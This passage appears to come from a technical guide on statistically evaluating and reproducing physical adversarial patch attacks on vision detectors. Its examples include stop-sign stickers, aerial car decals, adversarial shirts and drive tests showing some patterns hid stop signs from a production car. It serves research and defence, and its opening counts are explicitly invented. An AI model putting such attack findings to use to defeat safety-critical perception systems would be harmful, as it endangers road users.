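These invented counts show how many times the sticker hid the sign in the 20 triplets of each cell. All the triplets are eligible.

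| Printer | Camera | Daylight lamp | Warm lamp | Dim lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| A | 2 | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| A | 3 | 16 | 14 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 14 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The sticker succeeded in 324 of 540 triplets, or 60%. The control hid the sign once in every cell, or 5% of the time, so net success is 55%. Because the control's count is constant, it doesn't affect comparisons between cells.

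The average count is 12 per cell. Printer A's nine cells average 14, printer B's 12 and printer C's 10. The variation due to the printer is the sum of squared differences from the overall average, counted once for each cell:

$$SS_{\text{printer}} = 9\left[(14-12)^2 + (12-12)^2 + (10-12)^2\right] = 72$$

The cameras average 14, 13 and 9, which gives 126. The lamps average 14, 12 and 10, which gives another 72.

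A combination matters when its cells differ from what the separate effects predict. Printer C is 2 below average and camera 3 is 3 below, so together they should average 12 − 2 − 3 = 7. They actually average 3, which is 4 lower. Squaring this difference for each of the nine printer and camera pairs and adding the squares gives 36. Each pair has three cells, so the total is 3 × 36 = 108. The same method gives the totals for the other combinations.

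| Source | Sum of squares | Share of total | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 72 | 16.6% | 8 |
| Camera | 126 | 29.0% | 8 |
| Light | 72 | 16.6% | 8 |
| Printer and camera together | 108 | 24.9% | 16 |
| Printer and light together | 12 | 2.8% | 16 |
| Camera and light together | 12 | 2.8% | 16 |
| All three together | 32 | 7.4% | 32 |

The last column is needed because counts vary even when nothing in the set-up matters. The number of successes in 20 independent trials with success rate $p$ has a variance of $20p(1-p)$, which averages about 4 in these cells. Chance therefore adds about 4 for each degree of freedom. Each factor has two degrees of freedom, each pair of factors has four, and all three together have eight. The values in the last three rows are no larger than chance would produce.

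Most of camera 3's deficit comes from its use with printer C, where the sticker succeeded in only 9 of 60 triplets. With the other two printers, camera 3 scored 60%, compared with 65% for camera 2. Similarly, printer C did better than printer B on cameras 1 and 2. The shares alone can mislead because they make camera 3 seem to be the largest cause. The team should investigate the pairing of camera 3 with printer C before attributing the problem to either machine alone.

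The team should also check the individual prints, each of which was photographed 45 times with the sticker on the sign. If printer A's four prints succeeded 33, 31, 32 and 30 times and printer C's succeeded 24, 21, 23 and 22 times, the printers clearly differ. If printer A's total of 126 came instead from counts of 42, 38, 24 and 22, two of its prints would look like printer C's, and the evidence that the printers differ would be much weaker.

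A fuller analysis models each triplet instead of each cell's total:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + P_i + C_j + L_k + (PC)_{ij} + (PL)_{ik} + (CL)_{jk} + u_{\text{print}} + v_{\text{session}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the sticker works in a given triplet, $\mu$ is a baseline, and $P$, $C$ and $L$ are the effects of the printer, camera and light. The bracketed terms are the effects of their combinations. The terms $u$ and $v$ are random shifts shared by all triplets from one print or one session, which make this a mixed model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models for testing language models, where they separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

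The results describe the three printers, cameras and lamps tested, not such equipment in general. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, draws the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population. Three office printers give little information about the range of results across all office printers, and replacing one with a much worse machine would raise the printer's share of the variation.

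### Fewer cells

The smallest design starts from one cell and changes one factor at a time. In the invented trial, starting from printer A, camera 1 and the daylight lamp takes seven cells. This design misses the worst failure because it never pairs printer C with camera 3. Its counts run from 11 to 18 out of 20, which alone would suggest that the sticker survives any change reasonably well.

A Latin square uses nine cells, arranged so that every printer meets every camera once and every lamp once:

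| | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer A | Daylight: 18 | Warm: 12 | Dim: 9 |
| Printer B | Warm: 10 | Dim: 9 | Daylight: 12 |
| Printer C | Dim: 13 | Daylight: 15 | Warm: 4 |

This design does include the bad pair, but only under the warm lamp, where the sticker's success rate is 26 of 60, or 43%, compared with 52% under the dim lamp. In the full trial, the rates were 60% under the warm lamp and 50% under the dim lamp. The Latin square makes a problem with one printer and camera look like a problem with a lamp, and the mistake can't be detected from its nine counts.

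If 27 cells are too many, the team should usually keep all the combinations and test fewer printers, cameras and lamps. Two of each give eight cells. With printers A and C, cameras 1 and 3, and the daylight and dim lamps, the bad pair stands out, with 5 and 0 successes out of 20 in its two cells. The team learns nothing about the equipment it leaves out, and would have missed the problem without printer C. The print checks and a few trial photographs can help it choose the equipment that differs most.

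### Why 500 frames are not 500 trials

A video camera running at 25 frames a second records 500 frames in 20 seconds. If those frames all show one print under one lamp, any fault in the print or lamp affects all of them, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Yet papers often use frames as the unit of analysis. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022), a study of patches that fool face recognition, reports its attack success rate as the share of successful frames in videos of slightly moving faces.

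How much information the frames contain depends on how similar they are. If $n$ frames come from videos of $m$ frames each, and $r$ is the correlation between outcomes within a video, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent trials. With $r = 0.5$, ten videos of 50 frames are worth about 20 trials, while one video of 500 frames is worth two. Filming for longer barely helps, but filming another print does.

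If the 247 indoor frames of the stop-sign sticker are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 80% to 89%. The real uncertainty is probably much larger, because every frame shows the same sticker and success with the team's other sticker varied widely between videos.

A cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole groups of frames. To resample by print, the team does the following:

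1. Draw as many prints as the trial had, at random and with replacement, so that some prints appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the photographs of each print drawn, with their matching bare-sign and control photographs.
3. Calculate net success from that collection.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Suppose five prints, each filmed for 100 frames, succeed in 95, 90, 80, 30 and 5 of them. The overall rate is 60%. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of 56% to 64%, while resampling by print gives 27% to 90%. Even the second interval is probably too narrow, because five prints are too few to show the full range of variation between prints.

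The claim determines which groups to resample. The team should resample by print for a claim about a file, by session for a claim about changing outdoor conditions, and by vehicle for a claim about cars in general. If the same prints appear in several sessions, the team can resample separately by print and by session and report the wider interval, or fit the mixed model.

In their trial with real cars, Woo and Lee recorded 7,351 frames, but at 25 frames a second that is under five minutes of video, and it shows only three vehicles. They also compared the printed patches only with bare cars, so the physical results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of having a patch on the car at all. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated views likewise came from only three vehicles. When they resampled by vehicle, one resample in nine was the same vehicle three times. As they point out,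 a 95% interval can then exclude zero only if the effect holds on every vehicle separately.

### When no trial succeeds

A trial with no successes still limits how well the attack can work. If the true success rate is $p$, one trial fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which that probability has dropped to a chosen small value $\alpha$:

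$$(1-p_{\max})^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is a 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

| Independent trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The team therefore needs 59 independent trials, all failures, to bound the rate below 5%, since 58 give a bound of just over 5%. If one trial succeeds, the team needs 93 trials in total. It should fix the number of trials beforehand, because stopping when the count looks convenient invalidates the calculation.

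Shrestha and colleagues used this bound for their physical trial. They printed the decal at a reduced scale, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, one in each pair with the decal and one without, under three lighting conditions. In 21 pairs, the camera's distance corresponded to an altitude within the simulated range. The detector RetinaNet found the vehicle both with and without the decal in all 21, so the bound is 13.3%.

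That doesn't exclude the simulated rate of 12.1% for views from almost overhead. If 12.1% were also the true physical rate, 21 independent pairs would all fail about 7% of the time. The pairs also weren't fully independent, because they came from only seven poses. If the pairs from one pose always gave the same result, the trial would contain seven observations and the bound would be 34.8%. The right bound probably lies between that and the one for 21 independent pairs.

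The other three pairs were the closest shots of one vehicle, equivalent to an altitude below the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the bare vehicle in two of them, and the decal succeeded in one of those two, cutting the detector's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues report this success, but they excluded all three pairs because of the altitude, not the outcome. Including the two pairs in which the bare vehicle was detected would give one success in 23 and an upper bound of about 19%. However, they photographed no control decal, so nobody can tell whether the pattern caused that success or any decal would have done the same.

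The result for confidence was similarly fragile. Over the 21 pairs, the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence by an average of 0.024, and resampling by pose gave an interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which just excludes zero. One of the seven poses, which Shrestha and colleagues treat as an anomaly, had an average fall of 0.150. Without it, the overall average was 0.003.

They estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take on the order of 100 eligible pairs from a fixed position. If the pairs were independent, 24 would give a 95% chance of at least one success, but 100 would also let the team measure the rate, since 12 successes would give an interval of roughly 6% to 20%. Comparing the attack with a control takes more trials. If the attack succeeds 12% of the time and the control 3%, an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference requires about 130 independent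 trials of each.

A short pilot can show whether a model works on the object before any attack is applied. Shrestha and colleagues had also hoped to test a segmentation model on the photographs, but it located the bare vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24. They had not checked this before the session, and they recommend doing so.

### Variation between optimisation runs

All the counts so far come from tests of one pattern. Because the optimisation involves random choices, a second run produces a different pattern, and printing more copies of the first doesn't show how the second would perform.

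Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran the same optimisation ten times, changing only the random seed, and success rates varied by up to 3.75%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports similar results from four seeds. Shrestha and colleagues ran the same settings three times and got success rates from 12.7% to 17.2% on SegFormer-B0, so a team could by chance start with a patch about a quarter less effective than the strongest. These tests were all digital. Patches that score alike digitally may differ more once printed if one depends on finer detail or less printable colours.

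A run can also fail outright. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked the model UPerNet-Swin-T directly, their patch succeeded in 0.5% of eligible views, compared with 0.3% for the control. This was weak evidence that the model's design protected it, because the loss, which the optimiser was supposed to lower, had risen by 8% during the run. After they changed the loss function and the way the patch stored its colours, a new run reached 5.9%. Anyone who reports that an attack failed should check that the loss went down.

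Another check is to optimise a patch for a single image, which is much easier than making one patch for many scenes. Shrestha and colleagues did this for 24 images. Every patch fooled SegFormer-B0 on its own image, whereas their general-purpose decal worked on 42% of them. The optimiser could therefore attack the model, and the decal's lower rate came largely from having to work across many scenes.

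To test a method rather than a single patch, a team should optimise several patches with different seeds, print them on the same printer and resample the results by patch. If the budget allows only 12 prints, printing one copy each of 12 patches gives more information about the method than printing 12 copies of one patch, though a few duplicates are needed to measure the printer's own variation. The team should also choose which patches to print before seeing any physical results. If the original team printed the best of ten runs, a retest of one random run will probably score lower, even if both teams did everything correctly.

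### How to state a null result

When an attack doesn't beat its control, the team can report that it found no effect, that it has bounded the effect, or that its test was too small.

"No effect found" means only that the trial didn't detect an effect, not that the effect is zero. It should be reported with the counts for the sticker, the control and the bare sign. If the sticker and the control each succeed in 3 of 20 trials, for example, their true success rates could still differ substantially.

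"Effect bounded" is a stronger claim that requires an upper limit below a level the team chose beforehand, such as the original success rate or the lowest rate that would matter in use. If the control also succeeds sometimes, the limit has to apply to net success, so the team should take it from the resampled interval instead of the zero-success formula.

The test was too small if the interval still includes the effect it was meant to detect. The same data can be enough to test one claim but not another. For example, no successes in 21 independent trials would contradict an original success rate of 85% under the same conditions, but not one of 12%. Shrestha and colleagues therefore report only the bound and don't claim that the decal fails when printed.

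Hartnett and colleagues went further after testing patches against vehicle detectors in the Mojave Desert, and their impact statement calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". They tested one attack method with one Jeep at one site, and filmed 22 video sequences from a drone, some with patches and some without. They acknowledge that the study wasn't comprehensive and that some evaluations were qualitative. Even if all 22 sequences had carried patches, been independent and shown no success, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 12.7%. Their results support the narrower claim that patches from this method had little visible effect on that Jeep in those videos.

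## Repeating an attack from its paper and code

A second team rarely has everything the first team used. It may have the paper and some code but not the trained model, or the model but not the file the first team printed. If it goes straight to printing and the attack fails, any missing piece could be the cause.

### The order of work

The safest approach is to settle the software questions before printing anything, because software runs are quick and cheap and usually give the same result with the same files and settings.

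| Step | Compare the result with | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the model's weights, the pattern file, the code and the original photographs | – | Each missing item narrows the claim that the team can test |
| 2. Run the model on clean test images | Published accuracy without an attack | Wrong weights, labels or resizing |
| 3. Paste in the original pattern | Published digital success rate | Threshold, placement of the pattern or definition of success |
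| 4. Run the model on the original team's photographs | Published physical success rate | Threshold, or the choice of frames |
| 5. Print the original file, scan the print and paste in the scan | Step 3 | Printer, ink, paper or page scaling |
| 6. Photograph the print in the original conditions | Published physical success rate | Camera, light, placement, or something that nobody recorded |
| 7. Change one condition | Step 6 | That condition |

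A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Two copies of YOLO v2 with different weights can make different mistakes, so a team that trains its own copy turns a white-box attack into a transfer attack.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but it could save a lot of work with the stop-sign sticker. A second team could run YOLO v2 on the indoor video at both thresholds the paper gives and see which one reproduces the published number of misses. If neither does, the weights or the choice of frames probably differ, and printing a new sticker won't fix that.

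Recomputing the pattern should wait until after step 3. If the original file works digitally and the recomputed one doesn't, the fault is in the settings or the code. A team that can't get the original file can test only the method, and should run the optimisation several times before judging it.

In step 6, the team should also photograph a pattern already known to work with its own printer and camera. If this positive control fails too, the team should look for a fault in its equipment before blaming the published attack. A failure in step 7 contradicts the paper only if the paper claimed the attack would work in the new condition.

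### What the GRAPHITE code could reproduce

*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how a security analyst should rate the threat from a published attack. It divides an attack's feasibility into reproducibility, meaning whether an analyst can get the published result from the paper and code, and applicability, meaning whether the attack works in conditions that the attacker doesn't control. An attack that an analyst reproduces on a computer can still fail on a road.

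Their test case was the white-box version of GRAPHITE, an attack on traffic-sign classifiers by Feng and colleagues. GRAPHITE searches for a small patch that fools the classifier. It starts with a pattern covering the whole image and optimises it over 100 random changes, such as shifts in viewpoint and lighting, until the pattern fools the classifier in at least 80% of them. It then repeatedly removes the regions that contribute least and optimises again, until the attack fails. The last pattern that worked becomes the patch.

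Hamon and Junklewitz used the same model and the same set of German road signs as the original team, but wrote their own version of the attack. The paper didn't describe every step precisely. Some settings, including the number of iterations and the step size, appeared only as defaults in the released code, which had faults they had to fix. After these fixes, their adversarial images differed from those of the original code by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 levels out of 255. This average makes the match look somewhat closer than it is, because it includes pixels outside the patch, which neither version changes.

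They then compared success rates, averaged over many pairs of true and target signs:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.5% |
| Their version, with the original set of random changes | 75.4% |
| Their version, with no random changes | 68.4% |
| Their version, with a different set of random changes | 55.0% |

With the original settings, they came within about two percentage points of the published figure, so the digital result was reproducible. With a different set of changes, the figure fell to 55.0%, which they take as a sign that GRAPHITE may be overfitted to its default set. That is plausible, but the new set may just be harder for any patch. The paper is also unclear about whether they used the new set to make the patch, to test it, or both.

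The attack did worse in the applicability tests. In software, a change of perspective cut the average success rate from 70% to 23%, and brightening the image cut it to 35%. Combining changes of perspective, brightness and saturation with small errors in the patch's angle and colour cut success to between 7% and 18%. Results also varied greatly between pairs of signs, so an analyst who tested only one pair could get a success rate far from the average.

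For the physical test, they printed patches on ordinary A4 paper with an office printer, placed them carefully on a real European stop sign in a laboratory and photographed them with a Canon camera. Small camera adjustments could determine whether the attack worked. Distance and angle had strong effects, while lighting changes mattered less than the software test suggested. They present example photographs but don't report how often the attack worked, so the physical results can't be compared with the 75.4%.

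Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that they couldn't find a reliable way to produce robust physical patches in the limited time they had, even with expertise in both AI and security. This is good evidence that the attack takes a lot of work to repeat, but weaker evidence that GRAPHITE patches fail when printed. Hamon and Junklewitz don't describe scanning the print or testing the original team's own patch, so the pattern might have been fragile from the start, or their printing might have damaged it.

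### Three shirts copied from screenshots

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tried to repeat other people's physical attacks without their files. He zoomed in on the pattern figures in three papers on clothing that hides people from detectors, took screenshots and had them printed on shirts. One person wore each shirt outdoors, two metres from a phone camera, and turned about 20° to each side for six seconds, which gave roughly 200 frames per shirt. Niederhut ran the detectors YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on the frames and counted a success when confidence that a person was present fell below 40%.

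The copies never succeeded. The table sets that result beside the published rates for printed shirts, as Niederhut summarises them.

| Pattern | Published rate for a printed shirt | Rate for the copy, all three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt | 63% on YOLOv2, 52% on Faster R-CNN | 0% |
| Invisibility Cloak | About 50% on YOLOv2, about 0% on the other two | 0% |
| InvisibiliTee | None, digital tests only | 0% |

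Only three of the nine zeros contradict a published success with a printed shirt. The Invisibility Cloak shirt had already failed against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in its own paper, and nobody had printed InvisibiliTee.

The copies still had some effect. Faster R-CNN's mean confidence was 0.98 for the control, a shirt with a checkerboard pattern, and 0.73 for the Invisibility Cloak copy. YOLOv2, the detector that the Cloak was designed to attack, was unaffected, with a mean confidence of 0.84 for the copy and 0.83 for the control. The copy may have lost the features that worked against YOLOv2 but kept a more general ability to confuse detectors. Alternatively, the print may have lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence only because it was busy, and not because it had been optimised.

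A screenshot of a figure is a poor substitute for the pattern file. Publishing software may have shrunk and compressed the image, the PDF viewer and screen may have changed its colours, and zooming in does not restore lost detail. Niederhut's T-shirt print, at 38 × 20 cm, also looked smaller than the original. Print size made a large difference in his own experiments, where a patch he had optimised hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 43% of frames when printed at 35 × 25 cm and in 22% at 25 × 19 cm. For InvisibiliTee, he had to guess how to arrange the pattern on a real garment.

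Niederhut suggests that shrinking the figures could explain all the failures. When he reduced his video frames to a quarter of their width and height, the success rate of another of his patterns fell from 89% to 7%, and a similar loss would take the published rates to zero. The comparison is loose because he shrank the whole picture, including the person, whereas the copied shirts carried a degraded pattern at nearly full size. A direct test would be to print a screenshot of his own successful pattern from his PDF.

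His own patterns did work in the same procedure. One optimised for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector in 89% of frames, and one optimised for YOLOv3 succeeded in every frame. This positive control doesn't rule out a faulty set-up, because he filmed the copies after the season had changed, in visibly different light. The control shirt's YOLOv2 result and his own patterns' results are identical to those from his earlier experiments, so he seems not to have filmed those shirts again. The copies therefore differ from both controls in light as well as pattern. Filming one of the successful shirts on the same day as the copies would have removed this doubt.

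The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that someone who copies these patterns from a PDF shouldn't expect to go undetected by these detectors. It provides little evidence about whether the original shirts worked. Niederhut acknowledges most of these limits, including that his test subjects were colleagues.

### Why the aerial studies disagree

The studies of printed patches seen from above are harder to reconcile because each group used its own files. Hartnett and colleagues found no drone frame in which their patches worked as intended. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that patches on and around real cars cut a detector's objectness score by 25% to 85%, although the largest average cut in its results table is 80%.

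Woo and Lee report the same physical measurements as Du and colleagues' 2021 paper, so they don't add a second independent positive result. Their caption cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven score ratios and both frame totals match. The car park ratios of 0.509 in sun and 0.208 in shade come from a grey car and a blue car, but Woo and Lee leave out the column that identifies the car, which makes the results look like a comparison of one patch in sun and shade. A white car in the sun scored 0.746, so the difference may have as much to do with the cars as with the light.

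Woo and Lee ran new digital tests, and the results match the earlier ones well. The figures are the average fall in objectness on the side street for patches optimised without simulated weather.

| Pasted pattern | Du and colleagues | Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, on the roof | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Optimised, around the car | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Random, on the roof | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Random, around the car | 22.0% | 20.7% |

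The digital method is therefore reproducible. The reversal between pasted and printed patches also holds when Du and colleagues' own digital figures are used instead of Woo and Lee's, because the strips around the car worked better than the roof patch when pasted digitally but worse when printed and tested on the street.

That leaves Hartnett and colleagues against Du and colleagues, whose trials differed in almost everything that could matter:

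| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the optimisation | Increase the detector's overall error | Lower the highest objectness score in the image |
| Images used to make the patch | Public overhead datasets | 780 and 500 photographs of the two test sites |
| Random changes during optimisation | None, except resizing for one patch | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise |
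| Main printed size | 1.2 × 1.2 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m on the roof, 3.2 × 0.2 m strips around the car |
| Camera height | Mostly about 120 m | About 40 m and 60 m |
| Detector | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
| Measure | Inspection of frames | Average score with the patch divided by average without |

The measures explain only part of the disagreement. A 25% cut would lower a score of 0.90 to about 0.68, which is still above a threshold of 0.5, so someone looking for missed cars would see no effect. But on the side street, the roof patches cut the average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, which is low enough for the detector to miss the car.

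Scale is a better candidate. In the satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used for one of their patches, each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide was equivalent to a square 48 m across, about ten car lengths, but they printed it 1.2 m across. Du and colleagues kept the patch close to its real size relative to the cars throughout the optimisation. In a digital example from Hartnett and colleagues, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove the effect. They also made one patch with random resizing between half and double size, and it worked no better, but that range is far too narrow to cover the 40-fold reduction in the printed patch.

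After the attack failed, Hartnett and colleagues worked back through its steps. Patches pasted into the desert footage worked, so the desert background alone wasn't the problem. Close-up phone photographs of the prints caused many false detections, as intended, so the printer hadn't destroyed the pattern. But even a phone photograph of the patches on the Jeep showed no false detections on them. They suspect scale and lighting were the cause. It would have been cheaper to find this out with one print and a phone before hiring a drone.

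The type of attack may matter too. Hartnett and colleagues used Robust DPatch, which draws false detections to the patch and away from real objects. Even a working patch on a vehicle could replace one detection with another. Biton and colleagues also printed Robust DPatch, along with one other attack. Their patches lost most of their digital effect at half a metre, so this kind of patch can weaken even at short range.

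The missing smoothness penalty could be another cause. Du and colleagues used one, but Hartnett and colleagues don't describe one. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, their patch around the car reduced objectness by 79% with the penalty and 33% without it. Too much smoothing also weakened the patch, which reduced objectness by only 47% at the highest setting they tried.

The lack of a printed control weakens Du and colleagues' positive result. They tested random patterns only digitally, where a random roof patch produced 41% of the optimised patch's effect on the side street and 58% in the car park. They also made and tested each patch at the same site, from the same height. Their study supports the claim that an attacker who can photograph a place in advance can hide cars there from a known detector. Hartnett and colleagues tested a much harder attack, in which the patch was made from other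 people's images and used in an unfamiliar place.

Another team could separate these explanations using the code and data that Du and colleagues released. They could print the roof patch and a random control, then film both from 40 m and 120 m, first over a similar street and then over open desert, using the same detector. If the patch worked over the street from 40 m but not from 120 m, distance would be the likely cause. If it worked from 40 m over the street but not over the desert, it would probably depend on its surroundings. Shrestha and colleagues' trial with model vehicles can't separate the explanations, partly because they put the decal on a pickup's cargo bed, not on its cab roof.

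### Recent successes and partial retests

Newer papers still report that printed patches work, but the strength of their evidence varies widely. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, published in April 2026, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues introduced a patch called AdvAD, which they optimised on two detectors at once so that it would transfer to others. On one standard set of images, AdvAD lowered mean average precision (mAP), averaged over three detectors, to 28.3%, compared with 50.5% for a plain white patch and 32.1% for AdvPatch. The paper says that AdvAD "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in physical tests, but supports this with example photographs and gives no rate or number of trials. The photographs show that the printed patch can work, but a second team has no physical success rate to compare its own results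 with.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a better-controlled demonstration. The researchers attached a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed the pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector missed the person wearing the patch, but its confidence stayed above 0.9 when they wore blank paper instead, so the paper itself didn't cause the failure. The trial covered only close range, and the researchers say they couldn't strictly control the conditions.

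In August 2026, *AdvTiles* reported clothing that evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles around the body, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The researchers also tested clothing with an earlier pattern, AdvCaT, whose success varied widely with angle.

Tests like this are the most common kind of retest. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* also includes printed patches from several competitors, and Wei and colleagues' six-camera trial included AdvPatch and T-SEA. These tests are useful because they compare every pattern under the same camera and light. But the team running the test usually chooses the size, distance and detector with its own pattern in mind, and has little reason to spend weeks improving a rival's print. The older pattern may score poorly only because it doesn't suit the new set-up.

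Zheng and colleagues were comparing defences, so they had less at stake in whether the attacks worked. They printed 30 patches that could still fool an undefended detector, which makes their study one of the broadest recent checks that printed attacks work at all, although it wasn't designed to match each patch's published success rate. Independent attempts to do that with the original file and conditions still seem to be rare in 2025 and 2026.

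Unavailable materials can prevent a retest. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothing against detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The researchers left two earlier attacks out of their physical comparison because they couldn't get the special materials, such as films that give off little heat radiation. To repeat attacks like these, a second team needs the supplier and product number for each special material as well as the code.

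## Testing against a product on the market

A team testing the stop-sign sticker on a production car can't follow most of those steps. The carmaker doesn't publish the model's weights, so the team can't run the model on clean images or on pictures with the pattern pasted in. The team can only put up the sign, drive past it and watch the dashboard.

### What a product adds to the chain

The car's camera sits behind the windscreen, and the tester can't inspect its image processor or lock its exposure. The model is unknown, so every attack on it is a transfer attack. A tracker then links detections of the same object across successive frames, so it can bridge a gap of a few frames and may ignore an object that appears in only one. A car may also take speed limits from a digital map, in which case hiding the sign has no effect. The final output is an icon shown to the driver or the car braking.

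A dashboard icon shows that the car detected the sign at some point, but not whether the model found it in one frame or in all of them, so the tester has to count drives instead of frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines a hiding attack as successful at system level if the car doesn't show the sign when the driver has to react to it. That is before the car reaches a stop sign, but after it reaches a speed limit sign, because the tested cars displayed a new limit only once they were about halfway past the sign.

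### Three attacks and four cars

Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already worked when printed, on models other than the ones used to compute them. These were the method behind the stop-sign sticker, an attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao and colleagues, and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) by Jia and colleagues. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They then compared their success rates with the original results, using the same academic models and distances.

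| Attack | Published success rate | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign sticker | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the reruns came within three percentage points of the published rate. The rebuilt Zhao attack did much better than the original, probably because of different optimisation settings or training photographs. It isn't an exact copy, but the version used on the cars was no weaker than the original.

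For the cars, the team computed new patterns on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and two kinds of sign (a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit) gave 12 attacked signs. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands, which the paper labels C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises both kinds of sign, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits. The cars therefore have five recognition functions in total, and testing each with six signs gives 30 combinations.

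The team drove on the empty roof of a parking structure between 1 and 4 pm on sunny days, and kept to light levels of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each drive started about 50 m from the sign, farther away than the car could detect an unaltered one, and continued past it at 5 mph. They made three drives for each combination and three for each unaltered sign. All the cars showed the unaltered signs every time.

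| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Drives in which the car failed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| All | 2 of 30 | 6 of 90 (6.67%) |

The two successful patterns were the sticker attack computed on Faster R-CNN and the Zhao attack computed on YOLO v5. Each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three drives, although the original papers reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%. A product can therefore be easier to fool than an academic model. The Jia attack failed on all four cars tested here, although its paper reported a transfer rate of 89.8% and a success against an unidentified commercial car, so a product can also be harder to fool.

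Wang and colleagues compare their 6.67% with the three papers' average transfer rate of 51.6%. The gap is real, but the papers generally averaged success over frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. An attack that hid the sign in half the frames could therefore score zero when counted by drives, even if the car ran the same model used in one of the papers.

Three drives per combination also leave a lot of room for error. If all three fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 63%, and if all three succeed, the lower bound is 37%. The paper says that significance can't be calculated for a single combination because its results don't vary, but exact bounds like these don't need variation. Eighteen failures on one car are stronger evidence and, if the drives were independent, would put the average success rate of the six signs below about 15%. The team stopped at three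 drives because changing the signs by hand and circling back took over two hours per car. Thirty drives per combination would have taken at least ten hours, long enough for the light to change.

The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Models from the same brand may have different cameras and software, so the true coverage is unknown.

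### Signs that the car remembers

To investigate the failures, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. C2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit once they had passed. Ordinary trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds. These cars appear to store the sign's type and position and clear them only after passing it.

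With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work for the whole approach, while a false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car gets $n$ frames and a single detection is enough for it to remember a sign. If an attack hides the real sign in each frame with probability $h$, and a false sign triggers a detection in each frame with probability $s$, and the frames are independent, then

$$P(\text{real sign hidden}) = h^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign shown}) = 1-(1-s)^n$$

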